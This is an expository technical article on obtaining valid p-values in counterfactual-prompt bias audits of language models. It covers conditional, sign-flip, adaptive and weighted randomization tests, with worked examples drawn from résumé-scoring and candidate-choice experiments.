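# Valid p-values for bias audits of language models when the auditor chooses counterfactual prompts adaptively

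## Bias audits with counterfactual prompts and the conditional randomization test

In a bias audit of a language model, an auditor sends the model prompts that differ only in a signal of some protected attribute, such as race or gender, and checks whether the answers differ. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers fictitious résumés identical except for the applicant's name. With language models it is cheap enough to run at scale. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, each pair with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name, and had fourteen models decide which candidates should get a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, approved candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. The thirteen later models showed either no clear gap or one in favour of candidates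 with Black names.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so two sets of answers will differ somewhat even if the names have no effect. The auditor therefore needs a statistical test, which usually produces a p-value. Auditors also like to choose their next prompts based on the answers so far. For example, an auditor who sees an odd score for one nurse's résumé may test more nurses' résumés. The standard guarantee for p-values does not cover prompts chosen this way.

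### A résumé, two names and a score

Suppose an auditor prompts a language model with a résumé and a job description and asks for a score from 0 to 10. The auditor writes either Emily or Lakisha at the top of the résumé. The name is the *attribute cue*, $X$. The rest of the prompt is the *template*, $Z$, and the score is the *output*, $Y$. Two prompts with the same template and different cues form a *counterfactual pair*.

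Say the model gives Emily a 7 and Lakisha a 6. That proves little if it might have given a 7 and then a 6 to the very same prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, make this point against the common habit of querying a model once before and once after an edit: each answer is a single draw from a distribution of possible answers, and two draws can differ by luck. What the auditor can sensibly test is a claim about the distributions. This is the *null hypothesis*: for every template, the output has the same distribution whatever the cue. In symbols,

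$$P(Y=y \mid X=x, Z=z) = P(Y=y \mid X=x', Z=z)$$

for all outputs $y$, all cues $x$ and $x'$ and all templates $z$. It is a strict claim. A model that favours Emily for nursing jobs and Lakisha, by the same margin, for sales jobs has no average gap between the names, and the null hypothesis is still false.

To test the null hypothesis, the auditor computes a *test statistic*, a number that tends to be large when the hypothesis is false, such as the mean score for Emily minus the mean score for Lakisha. The p-value is roughly the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the model is unbiased, though people often read it that way. A p-value is *valid* if, under the null hypothesis, its probability of being at most $a$ is no more than $a$, for every level $a$. An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis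 whenever a valid p-value is 0.05 or less has a *false alarm rate* of at most 5%, so on average she will wrongly flag at most one in twenty of the models for which the name makes no difference.

*Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when there is a real effect. A valid test can have no power. For example, a procedure that ignores the data and always reports $p = 1$ is valid, but it never rejects the null hypothesis.

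### The conditional randomization test

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, proposed the conditional randomization test for problems such as finding which of many genetic variants influence a disease. The test requires the analyst to know the distribution of $X$ given $Z$, but assumes nothing about how $Y$ arises. Classical methods instead assume a model of how the outcome depends on the variables, and as little as possible about the variables themselves.

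This distribution can be hard for a geneticist to know. But the paper also lists cases where the researcher knows the distribution exactly because she controls it, as in gene knockout experiments. A bias audit can be another such case, because the auditor chooses the name that goes into the prompt. If she tosses a coin to choose between two names, each has probability one half, and she doesn't have to estimate anything. These probabilities are the *assignment distribution*.

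The test goes as follows.

1. Fix the number of templates, the assignment distribution and the statistic $T$.
2. For each template, draw a cue, run the prompt and record the output. Compute the statistic on these real data and call it $T_0$.
3. Keep the templates and the outputs exactly as they are, and draw a fresh cue for every template from the same assignment distribution, without regard to the outputs. Recompute the statistic.
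4. Do this $B$ times, which gives $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
5. Report

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of redraws with } T_b \ge T_0}{B+1}.$$

After a redraw, a score of 7 that the model gave to Emily's résumé may be paired with the name Lakisha. The new names are drawn without regard to the scores, so the $B$ redrawn statistics show how large $T$ gets when names do not matter. If $T_0$ is larger than nearly all of them, the p-value is small.

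The redraws require only arithmetic, with no further calls to the model. For a difference of two means, a laptop can compute 9,999 redraws almost immediately. Candès and colleagues name computation time as a major limitation of the method, but they were considering a heavy regression refitted for each of thousands of genetic variables. The number of redraws, $B$, limits how small the p-value can be. The smallest possible value is 0.05 with $B = 19$ and 0.001 with $B = 999$.

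The added 1 counts the real data, which is one of the $B+1$ arrangements being compared. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), found that many software packages leave it out. The p-values are then too small by about one over the number of redraws and can be exactly zero, which is impossible in a test that goes through every possible arrangement. Omitting the 1 often raises the false alarm rate above the stated level.

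### Why the p-value is valid

The proof relies on exchangeability. Random quantities are *exchangeable* if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. For example, ten cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, so the third is as likely to be the highest as the first is.

Write $q(x \mid z)$ for the assignment distribution. For a single prompt, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cue once the template and the output are known:

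$$P(X=x \mid Z=z, Y=y) = \frac{P(Y=y \mid X=x, Z=z)\; q(x \mid z)}{P(Y=y \mid Z=z)}.$$

Under the null hypothesis the output has the same distribution for every cue, so the first factor in the numerator equals the denominator and they cancel, leaving $q(x \mid z)$. Someone who saw the résumé and the score, but not the name, would therefore learn nothing from the score about which name had been in the prompt.

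With all the templates and outputs held fixed, the real list of names and the $B$ redrawn lists are independent random draws from the assignment distribution, so they are exchangeable. The statistics $T_0, T_1, \dots, T_B$ come from applying the same formula to each list, so they are exchangeable too.

The p-value is the share of the $B+1$ statistics that are at least as large as $T_0$, counting $T_0$ itself. So $p \le a$ only if $T_0$ is among the top $k$, where $k$ is $a(B+1)$ rounded down. At most $k$ of the $B+1$ values can be in that position (ties only make it fewer), and exchangeability gives each value the same chance of being there. The probability that $p \le a$ is therefore at most $k/(B+1)$, which is at most $a$.

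The argument is exact for any number of prompts, even five, and requires no formula for the output distribution. Scores may be skewed, lumpy or very different from one résumé to the next, and the model may be a black box. This is an advantage over the standard approach of fitting a regression and using its p-values. In simulations with 500 observations and 200 variables, Candès and colleagues found that the standard p-values for logistic regression fell below 5% in 17 to 19% of cases with no effect. In the worse of two settings, they fell below 0.1% more than twenty times as often as they should have.

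Statisticians call such a test *design-based* because it relies only on randomness that the experimenter put into the design. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) similarly defines the wider family of randomization tests as those in which the analyst compares the observed statistic with the values it would take if the treatment were randomly reassigned.

The proof also used nothing about $T$, so $T$ can be a difference of means, or the accuracy of a machine-learning model that predicts the name from the score and the résumé. But the auditor must apply the same procedure to the real and the redrawn data, and this requirement is easy to break in practice. Suppose she tries ten statistics on the real data, keeps the one that suggests the most bias, and computes only that one on the redraws. The test is then invalid, because $T_0$ was selected for being large and the redrawn statistics were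 not. It is valid if she computes all ten statistics on the real data and on every redraw, and uses the largest each time.

The choice of statistic determines the test's power, and therefore what a negative result means. A difference of means will miss a model that gives Lakisha more 3s and more 9s than Emily but the same average. Rauba and colleagues compare free-text answers using a similarity score, and they note that a failure to reject means only that no shift was detectable under that score. The full distributions may still differ.

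### Running one version or both

An auditor can use the coin in two ways. In the *single-run design*, which is the test described above, she tosses it once per template and runs the prompt only with the name that comes up. In the *paired design*, she runs both versions of every template in separate conversations and tosses the coin to decide which goes first.

The coin in the paired design protects the audit against changes in conditions between calls. The provider may update the model, or the load on its servers may rise during the day. If the auditor always ran Emily first, and second calls tended to score lower for some technical reason, she would find a gap in Emily's favour that had nothing to do with names. The coin would be unnecessary if the model were stable and the two calls were independent, because the two scores would then be draws from one distribution under the null hypothesis,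 and so already exchangeable. Rauba and colleagues make a similar assumption in their test, which pools and shuffles equal numbers of outputs from the original and edited prompts.

If a coin toss decides the order of the two names, drift does not invalidate the test. Each template has two slots, an earlier call and a later one. Under the null hypothesis, the joint distribution of the scores in the two slots does not depend on which name is in which slot. Given the scores, both orders of the names are therefore equally likely, so the test redraws the names by swapping them with probability one half. If $D$ is Emily's score minus Lakisha's, a swap changes $D$ to $-D$. The conditional randomization test for a paired design therefore amounts to randomly flipping the signs of the differences, and is usually called the *sign-flip test*.

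Here is an invented audit of five résumés.

| Résumé | Emily | Lakisha | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | +3 |

The statistic is the sum of the differences, which is 8. Five differences have $2^5 = 32$ possible patterns of signs, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. With so few, there is no need for random redraws; one can go through them all. Only the pattern with five plus signs gives a sum of 8 or more, so $p = 1/32$, or about 0.031. (The real data are one of the 32, so the count already includes them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes the added 1 in just this way, as putting the real arrangement in among the random ones.)

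With only five pairs, a small change in the data can change the p-value substantially. If résumé 4 had favoured the other name by one point, the sum would be 6. Four sign patterns reach that sum or higher, namely the one with all plus signs and the three in which exactly one of the one-point differences is negative. The p-value would then be 4/32, or 0.125. If résumé 4 had shown no difference, flipping its sign would not change the sum, so two patterns would tie for the highest sum and $p$ would be 2/32. The auditor must also have decided beforehand to test for a gap in Emily's favour. If a gap in either direction would have counted, the pattern with five minus signs would be just as extreme, and the p-value would double to 1/16. She would then need at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

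Pairing gives the test more power, as the same résumés illustrate. Suppose the auditor had used the single-run design, coin flips had assigned Emily to résumés 1 and 4 and Lakisha to the other three, and the scores had matched those in the table. Emily's mean would be 5.5 and Lakisha's 5.33. The gap, which averages 1.6 points within résumés, would shrink to 0.17 because scores vary far more between résumés than between names. The test would still be valid, but using the difference in means as the statistic would give it little power. The auditor is free to choose $T$, and a better choice would predict each score from the résumé alone and then compare the residuals between names. Single runs still make sense when there are many templates, or when the auditor can show the system only one version, as in an experiment where each human respondent sees one candidate profile.

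The large hiring audit had yes-or-no answers, so every difference was $+1$, 0 or $-1$. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs got the same answer twice and do not affect the test. In the remaining 1,396, only the White name got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black name did in 443. Gao and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which here is a large-sample approximation to the sign-flip test. If fair coins decided these pairs, about 698 would favor each name, with a standard deviation of about 19. The observed 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that.

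### If the model always gave the same answer

These methods are for models whose output can vary when the same prompt is repeated. If the model were truly deterministic, the null hypothesis would reduce to the claim that, on every template, the output is the same for all cues. One counterfactual pair with two different scores would refute that claim. The auditor would not need a p-value, no matter how long or how adaptively she had searched for the pair.

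Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, and they describe the resulting decisions as deterministic. If that were strictly true, their data would refute the null hypothesis for all fourteen models, including GPT-5.4-mini, for which they report no significant race gap. Even Gemma-4-31B, the later model with the fewest changed answers, had 547 pairs in which the name alone changed the decision. McNemar's test would then test a different hypothesis, about whether the changes go mostly in one direction across postings and names like these. That is reasonable to test, but a model could pass and still treat hundreds of candidates differently because of their names.

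In practice, temperature zero does not make a commercial model deterministic. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, as reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then 992 said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City". The completions differed because computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum. That order depends on how many requests the software is processing together, which depends on what other customers are doing. When the company switched to software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical.

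A later paper, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), likewise reports that in exact repeats at temperature zero, about 24% of runs of gpt-4o-mini and 9% of runs of Llama 3.1 8B produced distinct outputs. Some models don't let an auditor set the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than its default. Some hiring audits now account for variation between identical runs. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) ran every combination of name, résumé and job posting twice, and *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) re-scored unchanged CVs to see how much the answers vary.

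Rounding differences between runs are less likely to change a one-word answer than an essay. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding changes the model's choice only where the two leading options have nearly equal scores. In a yes-or-no hiring decision, those are the borderline candidates, for whom a slight effect of the name would also change the decision. An auditor is most likely to find a changed answer among these candidates, but a single change could come from either rounding or the name. An auditor with her own copy of the model can remove the ambiguity by running it with fixed-order software, which is somewhat slower. Anyone who audits a model through a provider's servers generally needs the conditional randomization test.

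### One fixed distribution

Candès and colleagues state their test for independent samples from a single distribution. For experiments, Ham and Qiu (2022) explain in *Hypothesis Testing in Adaptively Sampled Data*, this means that every pair of cue and template must come from the same distribution, independently of all the others. The proof requires less of the templates. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) presents the test with the templates held fixed, so the auditor can use a list of résumés written in advance. The auditor must also fix the number of templates in advance. Shaer, Maman and Romano (2022) point out in *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* that the false alarm rate is no longer 5% if an analyst recomputes the p-value as data come in and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05.

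The standard test requires the auditor to choose each template without using the names and scores she has already seen. An artificial audit of two pairs shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the name has no effect, and the two scores for the first résumé differ by 2 points in a random direction. The remaining résumés are either steady, with scores that always differ by 1 point, or erratic, with scores that always differ by 6 points. The direction is random for both kinds. If the first difference favours Emily, the auditor picks a steady résumé next, and if it favours Lakisha, the auditor picks an erratic one. The audit then has four equally likely outcomes.

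| First difference | Second difference | Sum | Sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| +2 | −1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| −2 | +6 | 4 | 1/2 |
| −2 | −6 | −8 | 1 |

A valid p-value would be 1/2 or less at most half the time, but this one is 1/2 or less in three cases out of four. (Real tests use a much lower level than 1/2, but two pairs allow only four sign patterns.) The test fails even though every coin toss was fair and the auditor changed no score, because her choice of the second résumé depended on the sign of the first difference. The sign-flip test counts $+2$ followed by $+6$ as one of four equally likely outcomes, but her audit could never have produced it, since a second difference of 6 points can occur only after a first difference of $-2$.

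## Gender in a candidate-choice experiment: the adaptive randomization test

In the two-pair audit above, the auditor let the name that came out ahead decide which résumé she used next. She could also have adapted the names. With fifteen names to try instead of two, she might draw them with equal odds at first and later draw more often the names whose scores look unusual. Ham and Qiu designed the *adaptive randomization test* for experiments of this kind. It gives a valid p-value when the odds of each cue change with the results, and it also allows some adaptation of the templates, though not the kind in that example. (They call the test ART, or AdapRT in *Hypothesis Testing in Sequentially Sampled Data* (2022), a revision of the same paper.)

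### Do voters care whether a candidate is a woman?

One of their applications comes from political science. In a *conjoint experiment*, a survey respondent sees two invented profiles side by side, each made of randomly drawn attributes, and picks one. Ono and Burden (2018), in *The Contingent Effects of Candidate Sex on Voter Choice*, used this design to test whether American voters are biased against female candidates. Each of 1,583 respondents judged ten pairs of candidates, half of the pairs running for Congress and half for president, which gave 15,830 choices. The profiles varied in 13 factors, such as gender, age, party and position on abortion, each drawn independently with equal odds for its levels. In the terms of a bias audit, gender is the cue, the other twelve factors are the template and the respondent's choice is the output.

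Ono and Burden found a small average penalty for women, and only in presidential races. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, objected that an average near zero does not show that gender is irrelevant in races for Congress, because voters might prefer women with some policy positions and men with others. They ran the conditional randomization test on the congressional choices, using a statistic that also picks up interactions between gender and the other attributes, and rejected the null hypothesis. In their simulations with 3,000 responses, this statistic had about 20 percentage points more power than a test of the average effect when interactions made up about 30% of the variance, and about 3 points less when there were no interactions.

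The average effect of a candidate's gender varies with the setting. Schwarz and Coppock (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Sixty-Seven Factorial Survey Experiments*, found that being a woman gains a candidate about 2 percentage points on average across studies worldwide, and somewhat more among female respondents.

The congressional half of the experiment used about 7,900 choices, all drawn with odds the researchers had set beforehand. Ham and Qiu asked whether a researcher could detect effects with fewer responses by changing the odds as answers came in, and what test would then be valid.

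### Rerunning the rule that drew the names

The auditor fixes the number of prompts, $n$, in advance. At prompt $t$ she has a template $Z_t$ and everything she has seen so far, and she draws the cue from

$$q_t(x \mid X_{1:t-1}, Y_{1:t-1}, Z_{1:t}),$$

where $1{:}t$ means "from the first to the $t$-th". This is the assignment distribution, which may now depend on the history. She can use any formula for it as long as she knows the formula and can run it again.

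Ham and Qiu state the null hypothesis one prompt at a time: given the current template, the current output does not depend on the current cue. The usual form of conditional independence, that the whole list of cues carries no information about the whole list of outputs once the templates are known, is false in an adaptive audit even for an unbiased model. A high first score changes the odds of the second name, so the auditor's own procedure makes the names depend on the scores. Stating the hypothesis one prompt at a time leaves the claim about the model unchanged. Ham and Qiu's proof also needs the current output not to depend on earlier names in the audit, so an auditor should run every prompt in a separate conversation and switch off any memory that the system keeps between conversations.

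To test the hypothesis, she keeps the real templates and outputs and runs her name-drawing rule again from the start. The first redrawn name comes from the original odds. For the second, the rule gets the *redrawn* first name together with the *real* first score, and so on to the end:

$$\tilde X_t \sim q_t(\,\cdot \mid \tilde X_{1:t-1}, Y_{1:t-1}, Z_{1:t}).$$

She repeats this $B$ times, computes the statistic on each redrawn list and uses the same p-value formula as in the standard test.

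A small example shows why the auditor has to rerun the rule and can't reuse the odds from the real audit. Suppose a fair coin picks the first name. If the first score is 7 or higher, the rule repeats the name with probability 3/4, and otherwise with probability 1/4. In the real audit, Emily came up first and scored 8, so Emily had a 3/4 chance of being second. With the score of 8 held fixed, the possible lists of names have these probabilities.

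| First name | Second name | Rerunning the rule | Reusing the real odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | Emily | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Emily | Lakisha | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Lakisha | Emily | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Lakisha | Lakisha | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The last column is wrong because if Lakisha had been first and scored 8, the rule would have favoured Lakisha for the second prompt, not Emily. Redraws from that column don't follow the audit's rule, so comparing the real data with them doesn't guarantee a valid p-value.

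Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, trace the idea of rerunning the assignment rule to work by Pocock and Simon in 1975 and by Simon in 1979. They credit Ham and Qiu with extending it to experiments with context variables, which here are the templates. They also point out that if the rule involves no chance, every rerun reproduces the real list of names, so every redrawn statistic equals the real one and the p-value is always 1. The auditor therefore needs to leave some chance in each draw. If she works through the names in a set order, or always picks the name with the lowest average so far and breaks ties alphabetically, the test is valid but has no power.

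### The theorem and the assumption about templates

Theorem 2.1 in the preprint (2.3 in the journal version) states that this p-value is valid for any statistic and any number of prompts, provided that the templates satisfy one assumption:

$$Z_t \perp X_{1:t-1} \mid (Y_{1:t-1}, Z_{1:t-1}).$$

The next template may depend on the earlier templates and outputs but, given those, must be independent of the earlier names. Nair and Janson call this condition "weak non-reactivity".

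The proof is by induction on the prompts. Suppose that, up to some prompt, the redrawn names together with the real templates and scores have the same joint distribution as the real data. The next template is chosen without regard to the earlier names, so adding it keeps the two distributions equal. The same rule then draws the next name in both cases, and under the null hypothesis the distribution of the next score does not depend on that name. The two joint distributions therefore still match after this prompt, and so they match at the end of the audit. Given the templates and scores, the real list of names and the redrawn lists are then exchangeable, and the counting argument for the standard test applies unchanged.

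Theorem 2.2 (2.4 in the journal) states the converse, that the assumption must hold if the redrawn data match the real data in distribution at every step. An auditor who violates the assumption can't fix this method by changing the test statistic or adding more redraws, because the redraws come from the wrong distribution. The theorem covers only this way of redrawing, so other valid tests may still exist.

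An equation from the paper's appendix shows what goes wrong. For two prompts, under the null hypothesis, the probability of a pair of names given everything else is proportional to

$$q_1(x_1 \mid z_1)\; P(z_2 \mid x_1, y_1, z_1)\; q_2(x_2 \mid x_1, y_1, z_1, z_2).$$

The outer factors are the odds of the two names, which the rerun reproduces. The middle factor is the probability that the auditor would have chosen this second template if the first name had been $x_1$. Under the assumption, this probability is the same for every $x_1$, so it cancels. In the two-pair audit above, where the cue is the order of the two names, this probability was 1 for one order and 0 for the other.

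Ham and Qiu considered drawing the names from the correct distribution instead, but decided against it because the calculation is hard in general and approximate methods might make the p-value inexact. Nair and Janson avoid the problem by weighting the redraws unequally, which requires the auditor to know how she chose her templates.

### How changing the odds can raise power

The test is valid for any known rule, but a bad rule can reduce power. Ham and Qiu looked for good ones in two sets of simulations.

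The first uses a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of repeated choice among options, or arms, with unknown payoffs. One arm has a slightly higher average payoff than the others, and every payoff has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The experimenter draws arms at fixed odds in a first stage, then changes the odds once to favour the arms with high averages and uses the new odds for the rest of the budget. The test statistic is the highest average of any arm. The paper reports substantial power gains over the usual fixed sampling. Its main simulations gave half of the budget to the first stage, and a later check with 15 arms suggested that 70% was a good choice for both weak and strong effects. How sharply the odds shifted after the first stage made little difference.

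In an audit, the arms could be fifteen names, one of which the model scores a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the rest. If the auditor has 1,500 prompts and assigns names with equal probability, each name gets about 100. The standard error of each name's average is then 0.10, so the true effect is 2.5 standard errors. If the auditor instead uses 750 prompts in a first stage, about 50 per name, and divides the other 750 among the three leading names, each of those three ends up with about 300 prompts and a standard error of 0.058. If the favoured name is among them, its effect is 4.3 standard errors.

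The other two leading names had high averages by luck. With 250 more prompts each, their averages will usually fall back towards the rest, so they are less likely to produce a high maximum by chance. The twelve names she dropped still have noisy averages, but she dropped them because those averages were low, so they rarely affect the maximum. Ham and Qiu give essentially this explanation: adaptive sampling reduces the noise in arms that looked like signals by chance, and it takes more samples from the real signal. Each redraw repeats the same search with names that have no effect, so the p-value already accounts for the auditor favouring names with high averages.

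Adaptive randomization doesn't help much when there are only two names. With 100 prompts and noise of standard deviation 1, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of 0.20 under an even split and 0.25 under an 80–20 split. Unless the scores are noisier for one name than for the other, the auditor should keep choosing each name with equal probability.

The second set of simulations imitates a conjoint experiment. Each profile has two factors with four levels each, and one of these factors is being tested. A pair of profiles has sixteen possible combinations of the tested factor's levels. The first stage samples these combinations with equal probability. The adaptive rule then gives higher probability to combinations in which the left profile has won much more or much less than half the time, with a little random noise so that no combination drops out. The test statistic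 is the total size of the tested factor's effects, including interactions, in a penalised logistic regression. Power is estimated from 1,000 simulated experiments per setting, with 300 redraws each, a 5% significance level and half of the sample in the first stage.

| Setting, with 1,000 responses | Fixed equal odds | Adaptive odds |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate main effects and an interaction | 59% | 67.5% |
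| Strong main effects, no interaction | 57% | 81% |

When the tested factor had no effect, both designs rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time, as they should.

The 24-point gain in the second row comes partly from the set-up. Only the first of the four levels has an effect, so a pair of profiles is informative only if exactly one of them has that level, as in 6 of the 16 combinations. At equal odds, 10 responses in 16 go to pairs that cannot reveal the effect, and the adaptive rule shifts responses away from those pairs. A researcher who already suspected that level could have achieved much of the same gain with better fixed odds. The same applies to candidate gender, where half of the random pairs show two men or two women and cannot help measure the average effect. A paired audit of a language model runs both names on every template, so it has no such uninformative pairs to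 avoid.

The respondents in the real candidate experiment answered in 2016 under fixed randomization probabilities, and nobody could collect their answers again adaptively. The power gains that Ham and Qiu report for conjoint experiments therefore describe how often a design would detect an effect, and they do not add a new p-value to Ham, Imai and Janson's earlier finding on congressional races.

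### What an auditor may adapt

In a bias audit, the theorem lets the auditor change the odds of drawing each name as results come in. If scores for the name Lakisha look low after 200 prompts, the auditor can give that name a quarter of the remaining draws. She can also drop some names almost entirely, or change the odds separately for nursing and sales jobs. But she must set the odds with a formula or program that she can rerun. If she sets them by intuition, she can't work out what she would have done if different names had been drawn.

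The auditor has less freedom with templates. If a nurse's résumé gets an oddly low score, she may try more nurses only if she would have done so whatever name was at the top. The conjoint simulation follows the same rule when it adapts its templates. The odds for the second factor depend on that factor's own history and on the earlier choices, but never on the levels of the tested factor. An auditor can ensure this by hiding the names from the colleague or language model that picks the résumés. With free-text answers, she would also have to mask names and pronouns in the answers.

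In the paired design, the auditor can safely use even the size of a gap to choose later prompts, because she can compute it from the scores in the two slots without knowing which name was in which. If two runs of a résumé differ by 4 points, she may look for similar résumés, provided that she doesn't know, or ignores, which name got the higher score. The signs of the differences are then still fair coin tosses given everything she used.

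But an auditor who suspects bias against Lakisha wants to test more résumés like those on which Lakisha scored lower. If Emily scores higher on three nursing résumés in a row, the auditor will naturally try a fourth, and if Lakisha scores higher, the auditor will switch to another occupation. Both choices depend on the names, which violates the assumption. The problem is even harder to avoid in the single-run design, because the auditor can find a gap only by comparing the scores of prompts with different names.

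An auditor who tests two attributes in one audit faces a further restriction. When she tests race, gender is part of the template, so the choice of gender must not depend on earlier races, and likewise for race when she tests gender. Ham and Qiu propose letting the odds for each attribute depend only on that attribute's own history and on the outputs. Each p-value is then valid on its own, but the auditor still has to correct for running several tests.

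### Switching templates after a lucky run

A violation of the assumption can look like ordinary good practice. Suppose an unbiased model scores pairs of résumés of two kinds. For *variable* résumés, the two scores in a pair always differ by one point in a random direction, while for *constant* résumés they are always equal. The auditor fixes the total number of pairs in advance and starts with variable résumés. After each pair, she computes the one-sided sign-flip p-value for a gap in Emily's favour. Once it is 0.05 or less, she considers the effect established for these résumés and uses constant ones for the remaining pairs, perhaps to see whether the effect extends to other jobs. At the end, she computes a single p-value from all the pairs.

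The constant résumés contribute differences of 0. Flipping the sign of 0 changes nothing, so these pairs leave the p-value where it was when she switched. She therefore rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value was 0.05 or less at any point in the audit. Although she used her full budget, as the standard test requires, the effect is the same as stopping as soon as she liked the result.

The false alarm rate follows from counting sequences of pluses (Emily ahead) and minuses (Lakisha ahead), all equally likely.

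With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, which is too large. With five pairs, it is 1/32, and she switches if all five are pluses, which has probability 1/32, or 8/256.

At six and seven pairs a single minus still spoils the result, since the p-value is 7/64 for five pluses out of six and 8/128 for six out of seven. No new sequences qualify. At eight pairs, one minus is acceptable: nine of the 256 sequences have at least seven pluses, which gives a p-value of 9/256, or 0.035. If the one minus came sixth, seventh or eighth, she had already switched after five pluses. The new cases are those with the minus among the first five pairs, and there are 5 of them. The false alarm rate for a budget of eight pairs is therefore

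$$\frac{8+5}{256} = \frac{13}{256} \approx 5.1\%.$$

Nine and ten pairs add nothing. At eleven pairs, two minuses are acceptable, because 67 of the 2,048 sequences have at least nine pluses and 67/2048 is 0.033. To get this far without switching, the auditor must have had at least one minus in the first five pairs and both in the first eight. There are 28 ways to place two minuses among eight pairs, and in 3 of them both come after the fifth pair. This leaves 25 new sequences, and the rate becomes

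$$\frac{104+25}{2048} = \frac{129}{2048} \approx 6.3\%,$$

where 104/2048 is the earlier 13/256. Continuing the count gives the rates below. The last column is for an auditor who uses variable résumés throughout and computes the p-value once at the end.

| Budget of pairs | False alarm rate with switching | Without switching |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 11 | 6.3% | 3.3% |
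| 13 | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 9.9% | 2.1% |

The rate without switching stays below 5% for every budget. It moves up and down because the number of pluses is a whole number, so the test can't hit 5% exactly. The rate with switching never falls as the budget grows, and it approaches 100%. After $k$ variable pairs, Emily needs a lead of about $1.64\sqrt{k}$ points. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the running total of fair $\pm 1$ steps eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{k}$. This can take a very long time, which is why the rate is still only about 10% after 20 pairs.

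If the auditor switched after the fifth pair, anyone who knows her rule can tell from the list of résumés alone that Emily was ahead in all five. The sign-flip test still treats 32 patterns as equally likely for those pairs, although 31 of them could not have led to this list. If she switched after the eighth pair, only five patterns could have led to the list. All five have seven pluses and one minus, so comparing them would not favour any one of them.

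## When the selection rule is written down: weighted randomization tests

If a program picked the résumés in the switching example, the auditor can calculate how likely each order of the names was to produce the list she got, and weight the redraws accordingly. Nair and Janson proved that a p-value computed this way is valid even when the choice of template depends on earlier names.

### How the weights work

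In the earlier two-pair audit, the first difference was 2 points in a random direction, and the auditor then picked either a steady résumé (a 1-point difference) or an erratic one (6 points). Suppose a program now makes that choice partly at random. It picks a steady résumé with probability 3/4 if the first difference favours Emily and 1/4 if it favours Lakisha. In the real audit, Emily leads by 2 points on the first pair and by 1 point on the second, which uses a steady résumé.

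| Differences | Sum | Chance of picking a steady résumé | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +1 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| +2, −1 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| −2, +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| −2, −1 | −3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Only the first row has a sum of 3 or more, so the weighted p-value is 3/8, whereas the sign-flip test gives 1/4. Under the original rule, which picked a steady résumé if and only if Emily had led, the first two rows would have weight 1/2 each and the others 0, so the p-value would be 1/2. Across the four possible outcomes of the original audit, the weighted test gives 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 1, so the p-value is 1/2 or less exactly half the time, which is the most a valid test allows.

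For an audit of $n$ prompts, write $s_t$ for the probability that the selection rule picks the template used at prompt $t$, and $q_t$ for the assignment distribution, as before. The probability of all the auditor's choices in a data set $D$ is

$$L(D) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} s_t(Z_t \mid \text{history})\; q_t(X_t \mid Z_t, \text{history}).$$

She keeps the real templates and outputs and draws $B$ new lists of cues. She can draw them from almost any distribution $r$, for instance by tossing fair coins. With $D_0$ for the real data and $D_1, \dots, D_B$ for the redrawn data, the weights and the p-value are

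$$w_b = \frac{L(D_b)/r(D_b)}{\sum_{j=0}^{B} L(D_j)/r(D_j)}, \qquad p = \sum_{b=0}^{B} w_b\, \mathbf{1}[T_b \ge T_0].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $r$ corrects for lists that her redrawing method produces too often. If all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to the standard one. The sum always includes the real data, so $p$ is at least $w_0$.

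### Why the weighted p-value is valid

The full probability of a data set, $f(D)$, is $L(D)$ multiplied by the probabilities of the model's outputs, which the auditor doesn't know. Nair and Janson's theorem requires only that the part she knows be proportional to the whole:

$$L(D_b) = K f(D_b) \quad \text{for all } b = 0, \dots, B,$$

with the same constant $K$ each time. In an audit, this follows from the null hypothesis. All $B+1$ data sets share the same templates and outputs, and if the cue has no effect, the outputs have the same probability in each of them. As with Ham and Qiu's test, the model must not carry anything over from one prompt to the next.

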